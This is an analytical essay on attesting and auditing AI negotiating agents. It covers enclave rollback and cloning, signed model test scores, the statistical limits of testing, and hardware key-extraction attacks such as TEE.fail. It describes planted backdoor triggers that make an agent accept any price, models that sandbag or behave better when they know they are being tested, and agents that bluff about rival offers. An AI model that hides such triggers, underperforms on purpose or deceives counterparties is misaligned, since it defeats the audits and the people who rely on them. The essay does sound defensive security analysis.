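A seller that knows the weights knows which model it faces, but the same model can bargain honestly under one prompt and bluff under another. A content filter like Llama Guard probably wouldn't flag a false claim that a rival has offered a better price, because it checks for abuse and dangerous content.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a monitor compares the agent's model, tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved values before the agent runs, and blocks the agent if any differ. So far this exists only as a simulation, without signed reports, and the monitor doesn't repeat the check when a request later reaches agents in other organizations.

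With a signed version, a seller could verify that the agent it meets on Friday has the same prompt as the one it met on Monday. But a seller that has never read the prompt learns only that it hasn't changed. The buyer could show the prompt to an auditor that both sides trust. The auditor would then know the buyer's whole strategy, and would have to judge from the text how a language model will follow the prompt.

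### The false number

The midpoint agent has no prompt, but its operator still enters the limit. A buyer who entered 70 instead of 100 cut the price from 80 to 65, even though the attested code ran correctly.

The buyer takes a risk by doing this, since a low entry may fall below the seller's ask. Lying can still pay on average. Suppose the seller asks honestly and the buyer thinks every ask from 0 to 100 is equally likely. If the buyer enters b, there is a trade with probability b/100. The average ask in those trades is b/2, so the average price is 3b/4, and the buyer's expected gain is

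(b/100) × (100 − 3b/4) = b − 3b²/400.

An honest entry of 100 gives the buyer an expected gain of 25. The best entry is about 67, which raises the expected gain to 33.3 even though the buyer loses a third of the possible deals.

A different pricing rule only shifts the incentive to lie. If the price were always the seller's ask, the buyer would have no reason to lie, but the seller would have more reason to. More generally, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides' limits are private and a deal may or may not be worthwhile, no voluntary protocol can guarantee every worthwhile deal without a subsidy. Better hardware can't change that. Cryptographers make the same concession when they define secure joint computation. They allow a dishonest party to enter whatever it likes, because even an honest go-between would have to work with what it received.

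An attestation that includes a hash of the entry at least holds the buyer to that number, but the hash must also cover a long random value. Otherwise the seller could hash every whole number up to 200 and see which one matches.

Some inputs are easier to check because they come from an outside source. A program can require the warehouse's signature on a stock count or the bank's signature on a balance. But an operator with three bank accounts can still choose which balance to submit, and nobody can certify the most a buyer would be willing to pay.

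### Nine runs, one result

An operator can also leave the inputs alone and choose among the outputs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can reach different results from one run to the next. Suppose two firms let an attested model on the buyer's machine propose how to divide a gain of 1, and the buyer's share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A single run gives the buyer 0.5 on average. But the operator can run n sessions and reveal only the best one. All n shares are at most x with probability xⁿ, so the best share exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ, and its average is

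∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

With nine sessions, the buyer can expect 0.9. All nine results have genuine attestations, including the eight that the seller never receives.

A nonce from the seller doesn't prevent this by itself. It rules out old results, but the operator can give the same nonce to several copies of the program. The protocol also has to make every copy produce the same result. To do this, the buyer can first commit to its prompt and data by sending their hash. The seller then sends the nonce, and the program derives all its random choices from it, so running the program again gives the same result.

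Checking an output by running the same computation again works for simple code, but it may not for a large model. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services with their own copies of two models, with random word choice switched off. In 100 queries the answers never matched exactly, probably because GPUs don't always compute in the same order and services use different software. Using the same software and hardware should remove much of this variation, but a small rounding difference can still change one word and then everything after it.

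The seller could instead take part in the session. Each copy of the program generates its own key pair at startup and includes the public key in its attestation. The seller picks one copy and encrypts its messages to that copy's key, so the other eight can't read them.

The operator can still cut the power after seeing a bad result and blame a crash. Suppose the seller allows one repeat, and the operator keeps the first share if it is above 0.5 and otherwise tries again. Half the time the operator keeps the first share, which then averages 0.75. Otherwise the second share averages 0.5, so the buyer expects 0.625 overall. To prevent this, the two sides can agree beforehand to treat an interrupted session as no deal.

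### Restoring an old state

Some agents have to remember things across restarts, such as that they have already bid. SGX lets a program seal a file, which means encrypting it so that only the same program on the same machine can open it. The operator can't read or edit the sealed file, but can save a copy and put it back later. In the midpoint sale, the buyer could restore the earlier file after each failed bid and keep raising the bid until a trade goes through.

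A rollback attack restores a program's saved state to an earlier version. Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rollbaccine*, describe a program that blocks access after ten password attempts. An attacker can crash it, restore the disk from before the count went up, and keep guessing without limit. When the program restarts, it can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash. Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, attribute the problem to the enclave, which protects a program only while it runs. Newer enclaves that isolate a whole virtual machine have the same weakness. *Chimera* (2026) describes how a computer in a voting system could vote, return to its earlier state, and vote again.

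The usual remedy is a counter that can only go up. Each time the program saves the file, it raises the counter and writes the new value into the file. If the file contains 6 after a restart but the counter is at 7, the file is old. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) builds such counters into small networked devices. But SGX programs in the cloud have no hardware counters, according to *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026).

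Even a working counter may not stop an operator from running two copies of a program at once. SGX gives identical programs on one machine the same sealing key and no way to tell each other apart, so any copy can open a secret that another has sealed to disk. Briongos and colleagues analyzed 72 applications and found 14 vulnerable to such cloning, including three that used counters to stop rollback. They also built a detector that lets a program detect other copies of itself from the delays they cause in the processor's cache. It was very accurate in their tests, but it can't detect a copy on another machine.

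Chu and colleagues instead send every disk write to backup machines, so that a restarted program recovers its latest state. This slowed most of their tests by no more than 19 percent. It doesn't help if the program acts before recording the action. If an agent sends a bid before recording it, the operator can cut the power between the two steps, without touching the disk, and the restarted agent has no record of the bid.

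In a sale between two firms, the seller can count the buyer's sessions itself and have its server refuse a second one about the same item. This works as long as the buyer can't come back under another name. Users of a public bot like the one on Telegram can't keep such a count, because they don't know how many answers the developer generated and threw away.

### Announced updates

The operator can also replace the program. A seller will notice the new hash if they check the attestation at every session, but not if they rely on a check from last month. *Dstack* (2025), which presents a framework for running ordinary server software in enclaves, points out that existing platforms lack robust ways to stop a developer from replacing a benign version with a malicious one.

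Updates are most dangerous when the new version can read the old version's secrets. With SGX, a program can seal its data to its own hash, but then no other version can open it, including one that fixes a bug. If it instead seals the data to the developer's identity, any program from that developer can open it, including a malicious one.

Services built on dstack try to avoid both extremes by keeping secrets in a separate key service, which releases them only to programs whose hashes are on a public list. Lit Protocol's *upgrade governance* explains that several key holders must approve each new hash before somebody deploys the new version in a separate step. The company says no single person can do both. In its dstack documentation, Phala tells operators to register the new measurement, wait for approval and a fixed delay, and then deploy. The delay gives a counterparty time to read the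 changes or walk away.

The delay only helps if somebody reads the changes, and a missing line is easy to overlook. Bankr's developers lost their rule against Grok's replies in a rewrite. The key holders also have to take old versions off the list, or the operator can reinstall one with a known flaw and use it to get the secrets. The key service can have flaws too. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* found that code that runs before the application launches could leak secrets from the default key service.

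### Who else has the keys

An operator with a copy of the agent's keys can avoid all these checks by acting in the agent's name. As Sokolov notes, a signature shows that a record came from a certain key but not what software was using the key. A developer who keeps a Telegram bot's login can post from the same account without the guardrail, and only a reader who demands an attestation for every message would notice.

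In late 2024, the AI developer Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the blockchain company Flashbots, tried to rule this out for a bot on X. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes the result, TEE_HEE, which had its own X account and Ethereum wallet. The wallet was easier to secure than the account because the program generated the wallet's private key inside an Intel TDX enclave and never sent it out.

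The X account was harder because its makers already knew the password. They gave the program the login for an email account. The program checked that this account had no recovery options and changed its password to one generated in the enclave. It then logged in to X, changed the password there, linked the X account to the email address, removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out all other sessions. After that, it requested an attestation containing the account's name. Anyone who had read the code could conclude from the attestation that the makers had locked themselves out.

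From then on, TEE_HEE posted every 30 minutes, and its makers could switch off the machine but couldn't write a post. This setup showed where the posts came from, but little about what they would contain. The makers' code still determined what the language model received, and it reached the model through OpenRouter, which they chose to trust. X could presumably suspend the account or reset its password. The makers were locked out for only seven days, after which the program was set to reveal the passwords to them.

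There was a good reason for the time limit. If a key exists only in an enclave's memory, a power failure destroys it, along with access to any money it controls. Sealing the key to disk avoids this loss but lets clones on the same machine use the key. A key service can pass the key to a new machine, but the people who approve the hashes then ultimately control the agent.

Companies now sell this kind of independence as a feature. One of them, Ritual, claims that a system that can't keep its own keys, memory and money isn't yet an agent. A more modest design is probably more useful to a counterparty. *Letting Untrusted LLMs Sign Bitcoin Batches*, a proposal on a developers' forum, treats the language model as untrusted and keeps the key in an enclave that checks every transaction against fixed rules before signing. If the rules are sound and nobody has broken the hardware with an attack like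 TEE.fail, a signature shows that the payment followed the rules, whatever the operator wrote in the prompt.

But the rules apply only to that key, so a buyer can send a second agent with a new wallet unless the seller ties each agent to something harder to duplicate, such as a company registration.

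## Attestable audits: tying a model's hash to its test results

The checks described so far let a seller identify the software that produced a message, but the seller still has to work out how that software will behave. Nobody can do this for a language model by reading its weights. A "certified agent" would be more useful if its certificate also included a signed statement that the model with hash h scored s on test set B.

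### Certifying properties instead of hashes

The wish to certify behavior goes back at least to Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), who complained in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that a signed hash "says nothing about program behavior". They also had the practical objection that a program with ten optional patches has at least 2^10 = 1,024 possible versions, and somebody has to approve the hash of each.

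Their alternative was a trusted virtual machine, software that runs other programs and controls everything they do. The hardware attests the virtual machine by its hash, as usual. The virtual machine then examines the program and signs a statement about it, such as that it can't open arbitrary network connections. It can also monitor the program as it runs. The distant party can send its own code to do the analysis. In the midpoint sale, the seller could ask whether the buyer's program can receive messages from outside, and wouldn't need to approve a particular hash.

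In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, published the same year, Sadeghi and Stüble worried more about misuse. A hash reveals a computer's exact configuration, so a film company could refuse to serve anyone who runs Linux. They proposed that a trusted third party examine each configuration and certify its properties, such as keeping programs strictly separate. Whoever checks the computer would learn only those properties. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, notes that Sadeghi and Stüble's proposal differs from the other in relying on a translation between properties and known configurations.

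Somebody still has to establish that a configuration has the property, which Sadeghi and Stüble admitted is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. Running a test is much easier, and recent work on language models mostly certifies test results.

### From the weights to a signed score

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for parties that don't trust each other. The model's provider won't hand over the weights, and the auditor won't reveal the test questions because the provider could train the model on them. Both have to use a cloud company's machines. (The similarly titled *Attestable Audit*, which certifies private source code, is a later paper.)

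The optional first step produces a smaller model that fits in an enclave. The provider checks the enclave's attestation and sends it the encrypted model M. The enclave then makes a quantized version, M_q, hashes both models, and signs a statement that M_q came from M.

For the audit, the provider sends M_q to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the test code and questions, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the enclave, and releases a single overall score R. A public log keeps the signed statement that links the model, the test and the score.

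The paper's pseudocode mistakenly leaves R out of the data that the hardware signs, which includes the hashes of the model and the test. The enclave publishes R separately, so if a developer copied the pseudocode literally, anyone could put a false score next to a genuine signature. The accompanying text makes clear that the signature should cover R too.

In the last step, a user talks to the audited model. A third enclave fetches the earlier statements from the log, loads the provider's model, and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed document that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R. If a model with an excellent score gives a dangerous answer, the user can take this document to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

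### What the prototype measured

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. They ran a quantized version in a Nitro enclave and compared it with the unquantized model on an ordinary GPU.

| | Quantized, in enclave | Unquantized, on GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
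| Similarity of summaries to a reference | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and 48 times more expensive. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times compares the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave with that of the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from not using a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with one could reduce the overhead to about five times.

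The scores also show why it matters which version the auditor tested. The design allows a provider to deploy the full model M based on a score for M_q, which the paper calls a valid approximation. That may be fair for an honest provider, although the two versions' MMLU scores differ by 7.5 percentage points. A dishonest provider could look for a model that misbehaves only at full precision. It is safer to rely on a score only for the model whose exact hash was tested.

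A score also depends on the code that computes it. The quantized model scores 51.4 percent on MMLU if the program treats answers it can't parse as wrong, and 57.4 percent if it skips them. A seller who sees only the hash of the test can't tell which rule the auditor used. In this design, the auditor may show the test only to a regulator, so the seller has to trust the regulator's judgment. Publishing the test would solve this but would also let providers train on it.

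For a negotiating agent, the larger problem is again the operator's private prompt. The toxicity test ran with only a short instruction to be a helpful assistant. To be useful to a seller, the audit would have to test the complete agent (weights, prompt and wrapper) and sign a hash that covers all of it. Every change to the prompt would then require a new audit. Jin and colleagues claim that attesting a guardrail instead has the advantage of letting the developer change the agent without repeating a full audit.

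### Extending the record to training

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) moved the approach to a GPU with enclave support and extended it to training. It runs on Intel's TDX with an Nvidia H100. When it evaluates a model, it signs hashes of the model, the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces for the model), the test set and the score, along with evidence that the GPU is genuine and properly configured.

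Training data, unlike most test sets, are often too large for the enclave's protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the operator controls. If the enclave hashed the data first and then read them again for training, the operator could swap records in between. The enclave therefore has to hash each record as it reads it for training. But training programs read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order.

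PAL\*M gets around this by multiplying. It attaches to each record its position in the dataset, hashes the two together, and multiplies the results modulo a large prime. For three records the result is

h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × h(d₃, 3),

which is the same in whatever order the program reads them. If the operator supplies d₃ when the program asks for record 1, the product contains h(d₃, 1) and no longer matches. The method requires the program to read each record exactly once.

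A provider can link several of these statements. One could show that model B came from fine-tuning model A on dataset D, another that B scored s on a test, and a third that B produced a particular answer. The verifier does not need to see the weights or the data. Someone the verifier trusts must still confirm what data the hash of D represents, just as someone had to publish the expected hash of a program.

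The extra work is modest. Evaluating Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU took 7.93 minutes instead of 7.73 with the test set in memory, and 8.78 instead of 7.80 with it on disk. A chat session of 50 prompts took 256 seconds instead of 227. In the abstract, the overhead of common operations is below 11 percent, but it reaches 11.4 percent in the tables, where it is calculated as a share of the new total time. Dividing by the original time, the more usual method, gives 13 percent for the chat session. None of these figures include the overhead of the enclave itself. Proving a single answer takes much longer (43 seconds instead of 15) because the system spends 27 seconds hashing the model.

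Chantasantitam and colleagues also used an automated prover to check the protocol. The proof shows that an operator can't forge a statement or replace its inputs unnoticed, provided the hardware works as intended and nobody attacks it physically. The proof doesn't cover the model itself, which could score badly on every test and still get a valid certificate of those scores.

### What a clean test supports

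Suppose an auditor runs n independent test negotiations and the agent breaks the agreed protocol in none of them. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on q is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 trials, the limit is about 0.1 percent. For the 500 prompts that Schnabl and colleagues used, it would be 0.6 percent if there had been no failures, but their model gave 12 toxic answers, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 4 percent. The difference between 2.4 and 2.6 percent in the table is therefore well within sampling error.

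Setting a low limit on an agent's failure rate requires many tests. At 1,000 tokens each, 3,000 negotiations would take 19 days and cost $174 on the prototype's enclave, compared with four hours and less than $4 on the GPU. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million negotiations takes about three million trials without a failure, or 52 years on the enclave and almost six months on the GPU.

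An operator can also weaken the result by auditing many versions of an agent until one passes. An agent that fails in 0.1 percent of negotiations has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the operator makes 20 slightly different versions with that failure rate and runs a new audit on each, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The log helps if it records every audit that starts, including those that fail or never finish. Otherwise the operator, who controls the enclave's network connection, can suppress the bad results.

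Most importantly, the limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and a counterparty chooses what to send. Suppose one message in a million makes the agent accept any price. The auditor will almost certainly miss it in 3,000 trials, and the certificate will be correct about random messages. But a seller who finds that message can send it every time, making the failure rate 100 percent. By the same formula, Freysa's 481 refusals would have put its failure rate below about 0.6 percent, but its players weren't sending random messages.

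Auditors can make the test harder by putting an adaptive attacker into the audit code. A clean result would then put an upper bound on that attacker's success rate for the number of attempts it was given, but the bound would not apply to a cleverer attacker.

The agent may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Schnabl and colleagues mention models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a model could also bargain more honestly during one. The enclave can't prevent this, because the model has to read the questions that the enclave hides from the provider.

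### Known code with unknown behavior

Testing covers only a sample of inputs, and for some programs even a complete description doesn't settle how they will behave in the untested cases. For example, a ten-line program could go through the even numbers above 2, looking for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and bid 101 if it finds one. Anyone can read and hash this program, but nobody knows whether it will ever bid, because Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, has been open since 1742.

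Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalizes this point. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how their code looks, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

For example, no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it ever bids more than 100. Suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then bids 101. The new program bids 101 if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

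People sometimes take this to mean that nobody can prove anything about software, which is wrong. The theorem rules out one procedure that works for all programs. It leaves room for a proof about a particular program, and for a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". (The proof-searching bots rely on this: when DupocBot finds no proof, it defects.)

Rice's theorem also assumes programs with unlimited memory. A language model that reads at most 4,096 tokens has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^20,480 inputs of that length. The main obstacles for language models are size and the lack of a readable structure, rather than Rice's theorem.

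### A trigger that testing can't find

A failure that appears on one input in a million may be accidental or deliberate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how a dishonest party could plant one while training a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) for somebody else. The model works normally, except that anyone who holds a secret key can slightly alter an input to get the answer they want.

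Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature scheme. Roughly, the altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Without the signing key, a tester could trigger the change only by forging a signature, which no efficient method can do if the scheme is secure. So no practical amount of testing will distinguish this model from a clean one if the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who could examine the model's internals might notice the signature check.

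The second construction remains hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. It depends on further standard cryptographic assumptions, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for certain learning algorithms that use random features, not for large language models.

A seller who knows only an audit's score is in a weaker position than the tester in the first construction. The matching hash doesn't help, because the auditor tested the same model that the operator runs, including the trigger. For example, a developer could plant a phrase that makes any buyer's agent accept the asking price, and then sell the phrase to sellers.

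Signed records of training, as in PAL\*M, would show that the provider used the stated data and algorithm, but they would not rule out the second construction unless they also showed where the random numbers came from. In that construction, the dishonest party can use exactly the prescribed data and algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers. The attested program could, for example, generate those numbers inside the enclave.

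Another response is to remove a backdoor without finding it first. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues study this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), which *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites.

### Proofs for short programs and for networks

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, including those that an attacker chooses. For the midpoint sale, one useful property is that the buyer never pays more than its bid. The program trades only if b ≥ a, and in that case

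(a + b)/2 ≤ (b + b)/2 = b.

This single line covers every possible ask, so the seller's cleverness doesn't matter.

The proof has to be about the code that runs, though, and computer arithmetic can differ from ordinary arithmetic. Suppose the program counts prices in cents and stores them as signed 32-bit integers, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647. If both sides enter $11 million, the sum is 2.2 billion cents. On typical hardware the sum wraps around to a negative number, which makes the price negative too. An attempted proof about the machine's arithmetic would fail and reveal the bug. The developer could then make the program reject large inputs and complete the proof.

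Such a proof is a better certificate than a test score. The buyer can publish it alongside the code, and the seller can check it with a small program without trusting an auditor. This is the idea behind proof-carrying code, which both 2004 papers mention. Sadeghi and Stüble saw it as a long-term possibility because even the companies that wanted guarantees couldn't state them formally.

Neural networks make both the proof and the statement harder. In many networks, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. An exact proof may have to consider both cases for every unit, so 300 units give up to 2^300 combinations (about 2 × 10^90).

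A faster method tracks only the range of values that each unit can take, not how those values are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, the method calculates that x − x lies between −1 and 1, even though it is always 0. Over many layers, these errors can accumulate until the calculated range is too wide to prove anything.

Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to state a property mathematically before it could be proved. "The buyer never pays more than its bid" translates directly into mathematics, but "the agent never misleads the other side" doesn't, because whether a sentence misleads depends on what the reader knows and expects. For an agent built on a language model, the practical approach is to prove that the wrapper enforces the payment limit and to test the model's conversation.

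### Is a partial certificate worth having?

Defenders of these systems compare them with the unsupported claims that buyers and sellers often rely on now. Jin and colleagues expect a growing number of public agents from unknown developers, some of them malicious. In such a market, an honest developer gains from proving even one fact about an agent, and users can compare agents on that basis. Schnabl and colleagues add that signed audits catch ordinary mistakes, such as mixing up two sets of results or deploying the wrong version. Regulators could also leave more of the cost of testing to developers without taking their word for the results.

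A rough calculation supports this argument but shows its limits. Suppose 100 operators offer agents. Fifty are careful, and their agents fail in 0.01 percent of ordinary negotiations. Forty-five are careless, and their agents fail in 1 percent. Five are saboteurs, whose agents match the careful ones until somebody sends a secret trigger. Each agent takes a test of 500 random negotiations and gets a certificate if it never fails.

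On average, about 48 careful operators pass, along with five saboteurs and fewer than one careless operator. A counterparty that insists on a certificate raises its chance of meeting a careful operator from 50 to 90 percent. But its chance of meeting a saboteur also rises, from 5 to 9 percent, because the test removes almost all the careless operators and almost no saboteurs.

The certificate therefore does harm if it leads the counterparty to relax its other precautions. A buyer who keeps a hard limit on payments can use the certificate to avoid careless sellers, and a saboteur who gets through can take no more than the limit.

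## TEE.fail: valid attestations from compromised machines

Every check described so far relies on a signing key that the machine's owner can't read. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues announced in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers with equipment costing under $1,000. They used the keys to sign attestations for software that wasn't running in an enclave, and presented the work at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

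### Keys from fully patched machines

The attacker must control the server's operating system and be able to fit a small device between the server's memory and motherboard. A server's owner can do both. Patching doesn't help, because the researchers' Intel machines already had "UpToDate" status, the best result a verifier can see. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues got it below $1,000 by buying second-hand, presumably not counting the server.

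The underlying weakness is that server enclaves encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Someone watching the traffic between processor and memory can't decrypt it but can see when a value repeats, and these repeats can reveal a key. SGX on older PC processors used stronger encryption, which Intel dropped when it increased protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption on existing processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

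On Intel servers, attestations for both SGX and TDX depend on a single certified key in each machine. Anyone who has one machine's key can sign a report containing any measurement, for either technology, on any computer. On AMD's recent Zen 5 servers, the researchers extracted signing keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine, despite a new AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. An attacker could extract the key to an agent's wallet in the same way. The researchers did not extract the attestation key from the AMD servers.

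The stolen Intel keys also defeated Nvidia's attestation. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU workloads without any enclave protection and passed the check without breaking the GPU, by presenting the attestation of a GPU in another computer as their own. A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU exists somewhere, but the verifier depends on attested software on the main processor to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. PAL\*M, which signs models' test scores, runs on the same combination of TDX and an Nvidia GPU, and its security proof excluded physical attacks. With a stolen key, an operator could run a cheap model and sign a statement that it was an expensive one.

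The researchers tried the forged attestations on software that people use. They broke TDX's guarantees for every application that relies on dstack, a framework for running server software in enclaves. They also showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for Ethereum, could extract its secrets and frontrun users without detection. Flashbots, the company behind BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a non-production copy in a lab, and that the live system admits only operators in approved clouds and checks their network addresses. Both accounts can be true, since the attack works for an operator who has physical possession of the machine and Flashbots doesn't currently admit such operators. The attack would start to matter for the live system if Flashbots opens it to more operators, as it plans to do.

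Better protection for the attestation keys would not prevent every attack, because an attacker can also steal secrets from a genuine attested program. Chuang and colleagues extracted a key directly from an enclave of Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, and used it to obtain the master key that all the network's validators share.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and EPYC Milan

Researchers had published two similar attacks a few weeks earlier, both on servers with older DDR4 memory. WireTap, largely by the same group, extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The group used that key to decrypt contract data on Phala and Secret and to fake proofs of storage on Crust, a storage network.

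Battering RAM needs a device that costs less than 50 euros. WireTap's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say that WireTap mainly exposes secrets, while Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. On Intel machines, Battering RAM lets an attacker both read and write protected memory. A machine's owner could therefore load the honest program, get a genuine attestation for it, and then alter the program. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the attack leaves no trace.

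A more recent attack uses only software and needs no physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker must fully control the host and be able to install old firmware on it, which a server's remote-management interface often allows. The attack uses two flaws, and AMD's embargo on the first ended on May 12, 2026.

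The root secret matters because AMD derives a different attestation key for each firmware version. In simplified form, the chip starts from the secret s and hashes it repeatedly, so that version v gets

k_v = H^(255−v)(s).

Anyone who has the key for version 11 can hash it once more to get the key for version 10, but nobody can calculate the version 11 key from the version 10 key. So someone who steals the key of an old, flawed version can't pretend to be running a newer one. But a thief who has the secret s can calculate the key for every version, including those AMD hasn't released yet, so no update will stop them. Other researchers had extracted these secrets in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage, but they had to open the server.

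| | Access needed | Equipment | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM** | Physical | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| **WireTap** | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 | SGX attestation key |
| **TEE.fail** | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Key for SGX and TDX attestations; secrets from AMD virtual machines |
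| **EPYC Milan** | Software control of the host | None | First AMD generation with SEV-SNP | Attestation keys for every firmware version |

### When the counterparty owns the machine

Intel and AMD both replied that their enclaves are not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a short announcement, confirms that the work extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors but does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations.

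The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), he calls physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers can fairly answer that they had already excluded it in writing, AMD in 2020 and Intel in 2021. But Chuang and colleagues found many applications that use enclaves specifically to avoid trusting the operator, and those applications can't rely on a guarantee that depends on the operator being trustworthy.

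How much this matters depends on who has the machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the standard threat model assumes a cloud company may attack through the hypervisor it operates but won't attack the hardware physically. This split is odd but makes some sense in a cloud, because a rogue administrator can log in remotely, while a technician has to enter a guarded building and tamper with a server. The provider also has thousands of customers and little to gain from cheating any one of them.

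None of this holds if the counterparty runs its agent on a server in its own office. The party with a reason to cheat then has physical access to the server, as much time as it likes, and nobody to stop it. In the midpoint sale, the seller wants an attestation because it doesn't trust the buyer, so it can hardly trust the buyer to leave the server's memory alone.

Suppose both sides send their encrypted limits to one copy of the midpoint program on the buyer's server. The buyer uses a stolen key to sign a document containing the published program's measurement, the seller's nonce and a public key generated outside any enclave. The document passes every check the seller can make, even if the seller has read the source and built it to get the expected measurement. The seller therefore sends its ask of 60, and the buyer decrypts it, bids 60 and gets the whole gain of 40. The buyer would have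 gained only 35 by entering a false limit of 70.

If the attestation key is stolen, an attestation no longer supports the claims that the operator loaded this program, that the program ran unaltered, and that the output came from it. This is worse for NDAI than for the midpoint sale, because a buyer who forges the enclave's attestation can read the whole invention and then "exit", leaving the inventor unpaid and believing that the program deleted the secret. TEE_HEE, the bot whose makers locked themselves out of its account, ran on Intel TDX, so anyone with TEE.fail's equipment and physical access to the bot's server could probably have read the passwords.

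### What the makers have changed

Intel says an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter where data goes in memory. Intel doesn't claim that the mode stops attacks that only observe memory, such as TEE.fail.

AMD responded to BadRAM, a 2024 attack, by adding a firmware check for one kind of memory manipulation when the machine starts. Its attestations record that the check took place. Battering RAM gets around the check by starting the manipulation later. In December 2025, AMD also released updates against another physical attack, which could have let an attacker run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these updates as extra protection against an attack outside the company's threat model, so AMD sometimes protects against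 more than its threat model covers.

*AMD & Intel Roll Out New Linux Updates For Today's Patch Tuesday* reports that newer firmware for EPYC Milan already corrects the first flaw. The update helps an honest owner whose server someone else might attack, but it does little against a dishonest owner, who can reinstall the old firmware. Shen and Qin assume the attacker will do this, and they propose changes to the chip itself, such as blocking writes to where it stores the root secret.

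### Moving the agent to neutral ground

The simplest response is to run the agent on a machine that neither side owns. Nitro Enclaves already work this way, since Amazon owns the machines. Jin and colleagues' guardrail system runs on Nitro Enclaves, so the only owner who could physically tamper with the hardware is Amazon.

With Intel or AMD enclaves, the seller also needs evidence of where the machine is, because a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a data center or a garage. Schemes that supply this evidence are called "proof of cloud." In one version, a trustworthy party records which processors are in which secure buildings. Each attestation comes with a certificate that identifies the processor, and the verifier accepts only processors on the list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects began adopting such checks after hearing of the attack. Intel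 suggests a related method, in which a platform's owner shows during attestation which machines it controls.

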